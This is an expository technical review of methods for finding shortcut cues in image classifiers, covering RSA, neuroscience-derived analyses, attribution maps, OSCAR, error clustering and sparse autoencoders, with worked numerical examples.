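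This requires knowing which cues to vary. In ordinary photographs, a confound may run through the whole dataset unnoticed. Splitting the data and checking that a result holds in each part doesn't reveal such a confound, because every part contains it. The researchers therefore see RSA as most useful for comparing a system with model RDMs for explicit hypotheses, and as least reliable for comparing two complex systems on natural images.

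Varying features independently does not help RSA detect a feature that takes up little of the representation's variance. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy and hard features were already independent, and RSA still mostly reflected the easy one.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in any network, even one with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as a confounder that raises CKA and related measures, and adjusts for it. After the adjustment, CKA was 0.43 between two ResNets with random weights and 0.72 between a pretrained network and the same network after further training.

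Hermann and Lampinen found that trained networks were more similar to an untrained network than to networks trained on a different task, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture rather than from what the networks have learned. But removing input similarity is poorly suited to the two failures described here. A single pixel is one of 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image and barely affects how similar two images are overall, so the adjustment would probably leave the mimic effect in place.

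It could also remove evidence of a shortcut that covers much of the image. If a network relies on background brightness, its activations will be similar for images with similar pixels, and part of that similarity is what a researcher is looking for.

The adjustment doesn't make different solutions to XOR look alike either. The squared distances between the four inputs are uncorrelated with the squared distances in either of the example's networks, so regressing out the input distances would leave the correlation between the two networks' distances at −1.

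### Changing the similarity measure

Another idea is to choose a measure that is less sensitive to variance. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance, which ignores the overall length of the activation vectors. Giving every direction in the layer equal weight would go further, but it would amplify the noise in most directions, which don't affect the output. In the network with an easy and a hard answer, at most two directions can affect it. Lampinen and colleagues think modified measures are worth exploring but don't expect them to solve the problem alone.

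### Checking by intervention

Researchers can detect both failures by changing a cue and recording the output, if they choose the right cue. Removing the pixel reduced the pixel networks' accuracy to chance, which distinguished them from the normal network more clearly than any comparison of RDMs. Changing the activations along the direction for the hard feature reversed the network's answers, even though that feature accounted for little of the variance.

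But an intervention tests only the feature a researcher has chosen, and researchers often choose features with methods that favour high variance. One common method, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two of these directions in a network, its accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature didn't recover until they kept at least four directions. Someone who searched only the top two directions would have found the easy feature, confirmed by intervention that the network used it, and missed the hard one.

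A strong intervention can also override the effect of other features and make the chosen one appear to be the only cause. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommended describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In their experiment, this check would have immediately shown that the easy feature was not a complete explanation, because it can't explain any of the hard answers. An image classifier gives only one label, which it could have chosen for many reasons, so it is much harder to tell when an explanation of its behaviour is complete.

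## How well methods from neuroscience transfer to networks

Neuroscientists also use methods other than RSA to find out what a visual system responds to. Several of these look well suited to nuisance variables, because vision researchers have long studied how the brain recognises an object at any size or position.

### The argument for transfer

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists should test their methods on artificial networks. Her argument has four premises:

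1. An analysis method requires data with certain properties, and it applies to any system whose data have them.
2. Activations from networks have the properties that many common methods require. Each unit turns a weighted sum of its inputs into an output, roughly as a neuron does, and many units work in parallel.
3. Researchers can observe and change every unit of a network, so they can test the hypotheses that a method suggests.
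4. A method is good if its hypotheses survive these tests.

The first premise can hold even if networks don't work like brains. Lindsay compares studying networks and brains to studying two animals that perform the same task. A useful method should apply to both animals, and it might show that they perform the task differently.

Lindsay concludes that methods which explain networks may also explain brains. This conclusion depends on a similarity between networks and brains, but someone who only wants to understand a classifier doesn't need that similarity. Lindsay is mainly interested in the brain, and she told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably benefit most if the two fields merged.

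The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a method can also depend on assumptions that nobody has stated. RSA does not formally require important features to produce large differences in activation, but it barely detects those that produce small ones. Lindsay acknowledges the general problem and hopes that tests on networks will reveal such assumptions.

Lindsay gives the example of testing demixed principal component analysis on a network that reads handwritten digits in images with different types of noise. The method looks for directions in the activations that vary only with the digit or only with the type of noise. If it finds them, the researcher removes the noise directions and checks whether the network reads digits more accurately. Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels: no interpretable result, an interpretation that suggests no experiment, an interpretation that suggests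 an experiment, and an interpretation that the experiment confirms.

In this test, removing the noise directions could fail to improve accuracy even if the method had identified them correctly, because the output might already ignore them.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers and video games. They recorded every transistor as the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

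| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable roles | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only some | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
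| Correlations between transistors | Weak between most pairs but strong across the whole group, as in brains | How the transistors interact, which is very simple |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences between parts of the chip | It missed an influence in one game and found a false one in another |
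| Reducing the activity to six components | Some components followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The tuning curves are the closest parallel to a search for nuisance cues. A transistor's activity varied with brightness although the transistor did not control brightness, probably because both changed between stages of the game. Similarly, a unit's activation could vary with object size because large objects in the test images tend to have a different texture.

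Removing transistors is an intervention, but it was misleading for another reason. Starting a game involves many operations, so a failure to start doesn't show which one broke. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can come much closer to this with an image classifier by changing only the size of a figure and recording the output.

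Lindsay replies that a trained network is a fairer test than a microprocessor because it has more in common with a brain. She also sees it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it, and they may design methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expect.

This reply limits what the chip can show about brains, but it doesn't explain away the tuning curves. The activity of a unit in a network can also vary with a property that the unit does not help compute. A known answer is valuable for detecting nuisance cues. Reference networks provide one without being as simple as a designed circuit, since the researcher knows which cue the network relies on but not how its units compute the output.

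In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), Lindsay and Bau again argue for testing neuroscience's methods on networks. Researchers commonly judge a model of the brain by how well it reproduces neural responses. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Han, Poggio and Cheung asked whether a good match supports one network architecture over another, and found that similarity scores have limited ability to identify an architecture's larger features. The experiments in which a single pixel produced a high RSA score do the same kind of test with a known cue instead of a known architecture.

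### Units that respond to one cue

For decades, neuroscientists recorded from one neuron at a time and described each by what made it respond most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such selectivity indicates a unit's importance in a network. They measured a unit's selectivity for classes as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

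where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0.

They then switched off one unit at a time (in convolutional networks, a filter's whole activation map) by setting its activation to zero, and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so switching off less selective units tended to increase error more. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, switching off selective units did no more damage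 than switching off others.

One objection is that switching off a single important unit can do little harm if other units carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but that switching off units cumulatively suggested selectivity is beneficial. It also describes work by Ukita in which switching off units strongly selective for orientation harmed accuracy more than switching off weakly selective ones. Orientation is closer to a nuisance variable than class is, and Morcos and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to selectivity for features.

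Changing what the network learns also avoids the problem of redundancy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that reducing it made them more robust to naturalistic corruption of the images. This method gives better evidence than switching off units, because the network can adapt to the constraint while it learns.

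The selectivity formula also works for a nuisance variable with two values, such as figure size. Suppose a unit's average activation is 0.9 for large figures and 0.1 for small ones, which gives it a selectivity of 0.8. If its output weight is zero, it has no effect on the score. Suppose ten other units have averages of 0.55 and 0.45, which gives each a selectivity of only 0.1. If each has an output weight of 1, together they raise the score by 1 when a small figure becomes large. A search for size-selective units would find the first unit and miss the other ten, even though only those ten affect the score.

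To test whether a size-selective unit contributes to a network's reliance on size, a researcher can show the network small and large versions of the same figure, with the unit on and then off. If the difference between the outputs for the two sizes shrinks when the unit is off, the unit contributed to that reliance. Measuring only the loss of accuracy is less informative, because the unit may also encode shape, and losing shape would reduce accuracy too.

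### Size and position in visual cortex

Recordings from macaques show that later visual areas keep information about an object's position and size. Neuroscientists once widely assumed that these areas discard it in order to recognise the object anywhere. Researchers compared V4, a middle stage of the visual system, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later one. They used 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories, varied each object's position, size and pose, and chose the background photographs at random so that the background gave no information about the category.

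Linear decoders recovered position, size and pose more accurately from inferior temporal cortex (IT) than from V4, an earlier visual area. A convolutional network showed the same pattern. Although it was trained to categorise objects, its top hidden layer, just before the output, gave the best results for every property tested, including size and position.

Training a monkey to recognise objects can further strengthen the information its inferior temporal (IT) cortex carries about their position and size. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compared monkeys with and without object training. Linear decoders recovered both properties better from the trained monkeys' IT, and information about vertical position was 20.5% higher. The absolute difference averaged 0.100, but its 95% interval was wide (0.023 to 0.168), so the size of the gain is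 uncertain.

Other recordings show a different trend across areas. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* used human brain scans and found that decoders could predict an object's position, especially its horizontal position, about as accurately from high-level areas as from low-level ones. The difference may arise partly because scans and electrodes measure activity at very different scales, and the choice of images probably matters too. A linear decoder has difficulty extracting an object's position from a cluttered photograph until earlier processing has separated the object from its background, a step that isn't needed for a single object on a plain background.

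The same difference may explain why training usually made irrelevant features harder to decode in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, which used simple artificial images.

These results suggest that accurately decoding size from a late layer is poor evidence of a shortcut, because networks that recognize objects well seem to encode size anyway. A fairer baseline is a network with the same architecture, trained on images where size doesn't correlate with the label. If size is much easier to decode from the network being tested, the correlation in its training data has probably affected what it encodes. Determining whether its output depends on size still requires an intervention.

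The design of neuroscience image sets transfers to networks more easily than the conclusions drawn from them. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* used images chosen to separate an object's shape from its category. On one image set, RSA's measure of shape information in human cortex fell from 18% in the first visual area to 10% in a late one, while its measure of category information rose from −6% to 40%. These opposite trends were visible because the images separated the two properties, just as a balanced set of stars and moons separates shape from size.

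### Tolerance to changes in size and position

Neuroscientists call a response tolerant if it still distinguishes objects after a change in a property such as size. In *Selectivity and Tolerance (“Invariance”) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, Rust and DiCarlo (2010) measured tolerance in groups of neurons by testing how well their activity discriminates between images and generalises across them. To test tolerance to size, one can train a decoder to tell large stars from large moons, then test it on small ones. If it is equally accurate on the small figures, the representation of shape is fully tolerant to that change in size.

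Comparing tolerance to different properties requires changes of comparable strength, and doubling an object's size isn't comparable to rotating it by 10 degrees. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2017) therefore matched the strength of the image changes. Neurons in monkey IT generalised more strongly across size and position than across rotation, and did so sooner after the image appeared. Deep networks showed a similar order, but low-level descriptions of the images did not.

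Networks and brains resemble each other less in how their tolerance to image changes varies from one processing stage to the next. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* discusses a companion study of human cortex and 14 convolutional networks, part of a research programme on changes in position, size, image statistics and spatial frequency (the balance between coarse and fine detail). Tolerance increased from lower to higher visual areas in people but decreased from lower to higher layers in the networks. The suggested explanation is that a network groups all the views of an object under one label without preserving the relationships between objects from one view to another.

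*Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* also found that brains and networks differ in their tolerance to image size. People viewed faces, scenes and objects at full size and at a third of the width and height. A face-selective brain area responded more to faces than to objects at both sizes, and a scene-selective area did the same for scenes. The network model's features were only partly tolerant to the change in size.

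A classifier can have low tolerance to size and still work when size changes. An example is the layer from earlier with one unit each for small stars, large stars, small moons and large moons. A shape decoder trained only on large figures assigns no weight to the two units for small figures, so it does no better than chance on small figures, and the layer has no tolerance to size by this measure. But if the network's output adds the two star units and subtracts the two moon units, it gives the same score to small and large stars, and its reliance on size is zero. This resembles the grouping of views suggested for convolutional networks.

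A network can rely on size even if one of its layers has high tolerance to size, meaning that a shape decoder trained on that layer at one size also works at others. If the layer has one unit for shape, s, and another for size, z, a shape decoder trained on large figures works perfectly on small ones, but a network output of 3s + 2z still depends on size. The decoder test shows only that some output computed from the layer could ignore size, and the network may have learned one that doesn't.

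### Factorization and invariance

A representation can keep size from interfering with shape in two ways. It can be invariant to size, meaning that changing the size hardly changes the activations, or it can factorize size, meaning that the activations change but along directions that don't encode other properties.

To measure invariance to a cue, one compares the variance in activations that the cue produces with the variance that other properties produce. A relatively small variance means high invariance. Factorization is the share of the cue's variance that lies outside the directions used by the other properties:

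factorization = 1 − (cue's variance within the other properties' directions / cue's total variance)

It is 1 if the cue's directions are perpendicular to the others, and 0 if they lie entirely within them.

Researchers tested both measures on recordings from V4 and IT. Object identity and other properties were more factorized in IT than in V4, and invariance was also higher. To test whether factorization helps decoding, the researchers rotated the data so that differences between objects overlapped more with differences between views of the same object. The rotation left average responses and invariance unchanged, but decoders identified objects much less accurately. This shows that factorization makes identity easier to decode, but not that the monkeys' behaviour depended on it, since the researchers altered only the recorded data.

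They also tested a wide range of networks on 4,000 images. Starting from 100 scenes, they made ten variations each of the object's pose, the background, the lighting and the camera's viewpoint, changing one property at a time. Trained networks factorized all four properties more than an untrained ResNet-50 did. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint. Networks with more factorization predicted brain recordings and behaviour better across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Greater invariance to pose or viewpoint was not associated with better predictions.

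A trained classifier can thus respond more strongly to viewpoint than an untrained one even if nothing went wrong in training, so low invariance to a nuisance variable is not evidence of a shortcut. High factorization is also not evidence that the network ignores the variable. The table shows three possible layers for the stars and moons, each with two units, u₁ and u₂. As before, s is the shape and z is the size, each equal to +1 or −1, and the images are balanced.

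| u₁ | u₂ | Size variance / shape variance | Factorization of size | Output | Effect of size on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | z | 1 | 1 | 3u₁ + 2u₂ | 4 |
| s | 0.1z | 0.01 | 1 | 3u₁ + 20u₂ | 4 |
| s + 0.6z | 0.8z | 1 | 0.64 | 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ | 0 |

The layer with u₂ = 0.1z is almost invariant to size and fully factorized, but a large output weight makes the output depend on size as much as it does in the layer with u₂ = z. In the layer with u₁ = s + 0.6z, size overlaps with shape, but the output weights cancel the size term exactly, leaving an output of 0.8s. Only complete invariance would rule out an effect of size on the output.

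Factorization is more useful for judging how easy a classifier would be to repair. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* explains that an irrelevant feature shouldn't disturb a judgement if the brain reads out the relevant feature linearly and codes the two features along perpendicular directions. In a simulation from the study that compared factorization in V4 and IT, a linear classifier trained on few examples did poorly when the directions overlapped, even though perfect separation was possible. Retraining the last layer on a small balanced dataset is therefore more likely to remove a shortcut if the earlier layers factorize it from the class.

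### Statistics for noisy recordings

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, and recording equipment adds more noise. A frozen network normally gives identical activations each time. Some of the statistics neuroscientists use are therefore unnecessary for networks, but others are still needed to deal with the uncertainty that remains.

| Tool | Purpose for a brain recording | Purpose for a frozen network |
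|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeated presentations | Reduces noise | None |
| Noise ceiling | Shows the best score that a perfect model could reach | None for one network, but useful for a group |
| Cross-validated distance between two images | Removes the bias caused by noise | None |
| Cross-validated distance between two sets of images | Removes bias from noise and from the choice of images | Still removes bias from the choice of images |
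| Testing decoders on new images | Detects overfitting | The same |
| Correcting for many tests | Limits false discoveries | The same |

A noise ceiling is necessary for brain recordings because even a perfect model can't predict noise. Suppose two recordings of the same brain area, with equal and independent noise, have a correlation of 0.49. A model that predicted the underlying responses perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.7, the square root of 0.49, with either recording. For a single frozen network, the ceiling is 1, so if a model RDM for size has a correlation of 0.7 with the network's RDM, noise can't explain the shortfall. Other properties must affect the distances, or the model RDM must have the wrong form.

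When a study is about a group of networks, differences between networks trained with different random seeds correspond to differences between people in a neuroscience study. The similarity among the group's members then sets the ceiling, as it does in the comparison with reference networks.

Cross-validated distances correct a different problem. Noise pushes measured responses apart, so two images can seem different even if the brain responds to them identically. If each of P channels has independent noise with standard deviation σ, then on average

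measured squared distance = true squared distance + 2Pσ²

With 100 channels and measurement noise of σ = 1 in each, the squared distance between two measured responses averages 200 even when the true responses are identical. To remove this bias, researchers measure the difference between the two responses in each of two runs, multiply the two differences channel by channel, and add up the products. The noise is independent between runs, so its contribution averages to zero. In a frozen network, both runs are identical and the result is the ordinary squared distance.

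The correction still matters when a researcher compares averages over different images. Suppose 20 photographs show large objects and 20 show small ones. The average activations will differ even in a layer that doesn't respond to size, because the photographs also differ in other ways. If V is the total variance between photographs within each set, this adds 2V/20 to the expected squared distance. Splitting each set in half, computing the difference in averages separately for each half, and taking the dot product of the two differences removes this bias. Showing the same objects at both sizes is better still, because the other differences then cancel.

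### How the lack of noise changes decoding

In a noisy recording, decoding accuracy partly reflects how strongly a cue affects the responses. Suppose two values of a cue are equally common and produce average responses a distance d apart, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 along the line between them. The best decoder is 52% accurate if d is 0.1, 69% if d is 1, and 98% if d is 4. If there is no noise and nothing else varies, it is 100% accurate in all three cases.

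Decoding accuracy is therefore a less useful measure of a cue's strength in a network than in a brain. Adding artificial noise would restore the difference between weak and strong cues, but the result would depend on how much noise the researcher added and to which units. Lindsay raises the same objection to studying noise correlations in networks (the tendency of neurons to vary together from one presentation of a stimulus to the next). It is simpler to report the size of the difference in activation alongside the decoder's accuracy.

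Layers of a network often differ greatly in their number of units, so a decoder that reads every unit can have an advantage on the larger layer. To compare how well V4 and IT separated pairs of images, the researchers used 126 recording sites from each area. Taking equal random samples of units from two layers likewise makes the comparison fairer, but it ignores some of what the larger layer encodes.

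Full access also makes false discoveries easy. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels just before its output. If a researcher tests each for selectivity to object size at the usual 5% threshold, about 100 will pass by chance even if none responds to size. This can happen even though the activations contain no noise, because the test images are a sample, and large objects in that sample may differ from small ones in other ways.

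### One network or many

Neuroscientists can rarely study more than a few animals, and they can't raise the same animal again from a different starting point. Researchers who study networks can retrain a network from as many random seeds as their compute budget allows, and the number they need depends on the question they want to answer.

Someone checking a classifier that a hospital already uses needs to study that particular network. Testing it on more images estimates its reliance on a cue more precisely, and results from networks trained with other seeds can't replace that estimate. But even a test with a million images can't show that the training procedure usually produces the same reliance, because it covers only one network trained that way.

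For a claim about training, each trained network counts as one observation. Suppose a researcher trains three networks with a shortcut in the data and three without, and all three in the shortcut group rely on the cue more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to divide six networks into two groups of three, so the probability of this result is 5% if the shortcut makes no difference. With five networks in each group, there are 252 ways, and the probability of the same result falls to about 0.4%.

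## Finding cues that nobody has named in advance

Size sweeps, decoders and model RDMs cannot find a cue that nobody suspects, because someone must first choose to vary size, label images with the cue's value, or make a prediction about a particular cue. Suppose the star images happen to have slightly lighter backgrounds than the moon images, and a network computes 2s + 3b, where s is the shape and b is the background brightness, each coded as +1 or −1. A tester who varies size and position finds no effect, and changing the shape moves the score by 4, as it should. The tester has no reason from these results to suspect the background, although changing its brightness would move the score by 6.

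Nobody can list every possible cue, so a search has to start from the network. A tester can look at the regions of an image that contribute to the output, the images the network gets wrong, or the internal units that contribute most to a class. Each search only produces candidates, which the tester has to check by changing the cue.

### What an attribution map computes

An attribution map is a heat map that assigns each pixel a share of the responsibility for a classifier's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods divide up the score itself. For a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of pixels,

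score = Σ w(i) × x(i)

the gradient at pixel i is the weight w(i), and the pixel's share of the score is w(i) × x(i). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) extends this division to deep networks. It starts with the class score and works back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer. It weights each filter's activation map by how strongly the class score responds to that filter and adds up the weighted maps, which gives a coarse picture of the important regions.

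A map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a star, the network might be using the star's outline, size or brightness. A map can also omit evidence from dark areas. A network might recognise small figures by the black pixels around them, but if black is coded as 0, each of those pixels gets a share of w(i) × 0 = 0.

### Clustering the maps

The best-known cue discovered with attribution maps is a photographer's watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The maps highlighted the watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other.

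Inspecting thousands of LRP maps one at a time is slow, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) partly automates the work. It shrinks the maps, clusters similar ones, and leaves a person to inspect each cluster. A watermark in the same corner of many photographs produces maps with high relevance in that corner, so these maps tend to form their own cluster. The person doesn't need to suspect watermarks beforehand, but has to recognise what the images in the cluster share. The method is less suited to a cue whose position varies, such as a coloured dot at a random place in each image, because the maps then have no common pattern.

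### OSCAR: locating a cue that people can't see

Inspecting maps by eye doesn't help when the cue is invisible to people, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR for such cases. It compares the network under investigation with two others: a balanced network, trained for the same task on data where the suspected attribute doesn't predict the label, and an attribute network, trained to predict the attribute itself. The comparison has four steps:

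1. Compute an attribution map for every test image and each of the three networks.
2. Divide the maps into regions, average the attribution in each region, and rank the regions within each image.
3. Take each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking of regions per network.
4. Calculate the partial correlation between the rankings of the investigated network and the attribute network, controlling for the balanced network's ranking.

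The last step uses regression to remove whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict from the other two rankings, then correlates what remains. If the investigated network and the attribute network have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with the balanced network, the partial correlation is

(0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.4²)) = 0.76

A high value means that the two networks favour the same regions to a degree that the task alone doesn't explain.

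Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks in which they had made a person's sex predict the label. The first was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The 10,000 training images for this task included only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The other two were to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

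They then added more of the rare combinations, up to 40% of the training images. The partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces, while worst-group accuracy rose. A decoder would not have revealed this change, because it recovered gender almost equally well from the most biased ResNet-50 for faces (AUC 0.982) and the balanced one (AUC 0.972).

For faces, regions around the lower face contributed most to the correlation. To test whether these regions mattered, the researchers weakened the activations there and strengthened those in regions shared with the balanced network. The ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged only 21.1% when they shuffled the weights between regions. This is good evidence that OSCAR had found the regions that mattered. For X-rays, the same adjustment raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy only from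 25.9% to 30.3%, and slightly lowered InceptionV3's.

OSCAR needs the attribute's value for each training image, but nobody has to mark the shortcut in the images. It can therefore show where a network may be picking up a patient's sex, but not whether sex, rather than the scanner or the patient's age, is the attribute to worry about.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide shortcuts whose position varies between images. If a cue is at the top left in half of the images and at the bottom right in the rest, neither region has a particularly high median rank. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the partial correlation separately for each image, using the same three kinds of network and a 56 × 56 grid of regions.

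After the regression, each region has two leftover values, one for the investigated network and one for the attribute network. The researchers standardise both and multiply them to get the region's contribution to the correlation. They keep only the positive contributions, which form a "shortcut map". They make a "task map" with the same calculation, but with the balanced and attribute networks swapped. They then join the two maps for each image and apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes every image as a mixture of a few recurring patterns (eight in the main experiments).

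In the X-rays, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, and the task maps highlighted the lungs. In Waterbirds, the task maps concentrated near the centre, where the birds usually are, and the shortcut maps were more spread out.

To check whether the patterns helped find errors, the researchers learned them from half of the test images and measured each pattern's error rate. They then gave every image in the other half a risk score, which is the average of these error rates weighted by the image's mix of patterns. For example, an image that is 70% a pattern with 30% errors and 30% a pattern with 10% errors has a risk score of 24%. The table shows the share of all errors that were in the 20% of images with the highest scores.

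| Images | Cue | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | Gender | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| CheXpert X-rays | Sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Camelyon17 tissue samples | Medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| ISIC 2019 skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 40.2% | 31.5% |

Choosing images at random would find 20% of the errors, but that baseline is easy to beat for someone who already knows the attribute. If every error fell in the two rare combinations of label and attribute, which make up half of this test set, choosing at random from those two groups would find 40%. The selections also varied between training runs, with two networks trained the same way sharing 26% to 53% of their selected images, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

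Masking regions of the images gave mixed support to the shortcut maps. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, masking the top task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions, so the task maps had evidently marked regions that the network needed. Masking the top shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups, whereas removing a shortcut should narrow it. On the X-rays, masking the shortcut regions narrowed ResNet-50's gap by 5.9 points, but random masking narrowed it by 5.7. The result for the vision transformer was more convincing, since the gap narrowed by 7.3 points with the shortcut masks and widened by 23.2 with random ones.

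A region contributes positively if both networks rank it unexpectedly high or both rank it unexpectedly low, so a bright spot on a shortcut map doesn't always mark a region that the network relies on. Some cues also have no location to cover up. For example, the medical centre may affect the staining and colour of a whole tissue sample.

This method also needs a named attribute. Achara and colleagues suggest first using other methods to find groups of images with many errors, which can give ideas for attributes to test.

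### Grouping a classifier's errors

Searching through errors requires no attribution map. The tester represents each test image as a vector, such as its activations in a late layer, and groups similar images within each class. The tester then picks out the groups with unusually high error rates and looks for something that their images share but that most correctly classified images of the same class lack.

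The method works best on the network that computes 2s + 3z, where z is the figure's size. Of 1,000 held-out images, 475 are large stars, 25 are small stars, 25 are large moons and 475 are small moons. The network misclassifies only the 25 small stars and the 25 large moons. Every misclassified star is small and every correctly classified star is large, so a tester who had never thought about size would probably notice the difference.

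Grouping finds this only if the vectors separate small figures from large ones. Some evidence suggests that a classifier's activations often separate images by the shortcuts it uses. Le and colleagues plotted the last-layer activations of a ResNet-18 in two dimensions. Within each class, skin lesion images clustered by whether they contained a coloured patch, and Waterbirds images clustered by background. In a vision transformer, images from different classes tended to mix if they shared a cue. The researchers judged the plots by eye and looked at known cues, so the plots don't establish how often a search would find an unknown one.

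A network can also rely on a shortcut without making the errors that would reveal it. The network 3s + 2z classifies all 1,000 images correctly, even though its score depends on size. The skin-lesion archive is more worrying because coloured patches appear only in its benign images, so a held-out set from the archive can't contain a malignant lesion that a network missed because of a patch. Error grouping works best when exceptions to the correlation are common enough to form a group but rare enough that the network hasn't learned to handle them.

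Chance also produces misleading groups. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of images at random, and a tester divides the images into 100 groups of 20. One or two groups will probably have an error rate of at least 20%, and a person looking for a feature shared by the images in such a group may well find one. Measuring the error rates again on new images, as in the risk-score experiment, removes most of these false leads. The tester still doesn't know what caused the errors in the remaining groups, and has to change the suspected cue to find out, as in the background swaps with Waterbirds.

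### Searching a network's internal features

Internal features can reveal a shortcut even when the network makes no errors. In most image classifiers, the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of its inputs, so one can calculate how much each unit adds to a class. A simple measure is

contribution = weight × (average activation on the class − average activation on all images)

A unit with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. A unit with a weight of 0.5 but averages of 3 and 1 contributes 1, so it does more to favour that class. The tester ranks the units by contribution, looks at the images that most activate the top ones, and decides what each unit responds to. This avoids inspecting units that encode a cue but have no effect on the output. Inspecting five units for each of the 1,000 classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would still take 5,000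 judgements.

Units that respond to several things make the judgement harder. Le and colleagues measured this with a "neuron spurious score", which uses Grad-CAM to make a heat map for a single unit and keeps only the strongly highlighted area:

score = highlighted area inside the cue / total highlighted area

Each unit's score is an average over 50 training images. Computing it requires an outline of the cue in each image, so it can't find an unknown cue, but it shows how a network stores a known one. In a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units with high scores consistently responded to the coloured patch, and units with low scores responded to the lesion. Units with intermediate scores responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. A tester who looked at only a few images might describe such a unit as a lesion detector and miss its response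 to patches.

Setting the output weights of all units with scores above 0.7 to zero raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 37% to only 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 51%, or to 56% with the high-scoring units removed first. Much of the shortcut's effect must therefore come from other units. In vision transformers, Le and colleagues found it harder to identify a clear set of units that encoded only the spurious feature.

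One response is to look for directions in the activations instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for each image:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a direction, or "feature", and each a is that feature's strength in the image. If h feeds directly into a class score with weights w, removing feature k lowers the score by a(k) × (w · d(k)). For instance, if the weights for shape and size are 3 and 2, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an effect of 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4 per unit of strength. The tester can rank features by this effect and inspect their images, just as with units.

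The example also shows that a feature can still mix two cues. The autoencoder is trained to minimise the error in the rebuilt activations, so it can drop a low-variance cue with little increase in that error, even if the output depends on the cue. Measuring how much the class scores change when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones would show that something important was missing, but not what it was.

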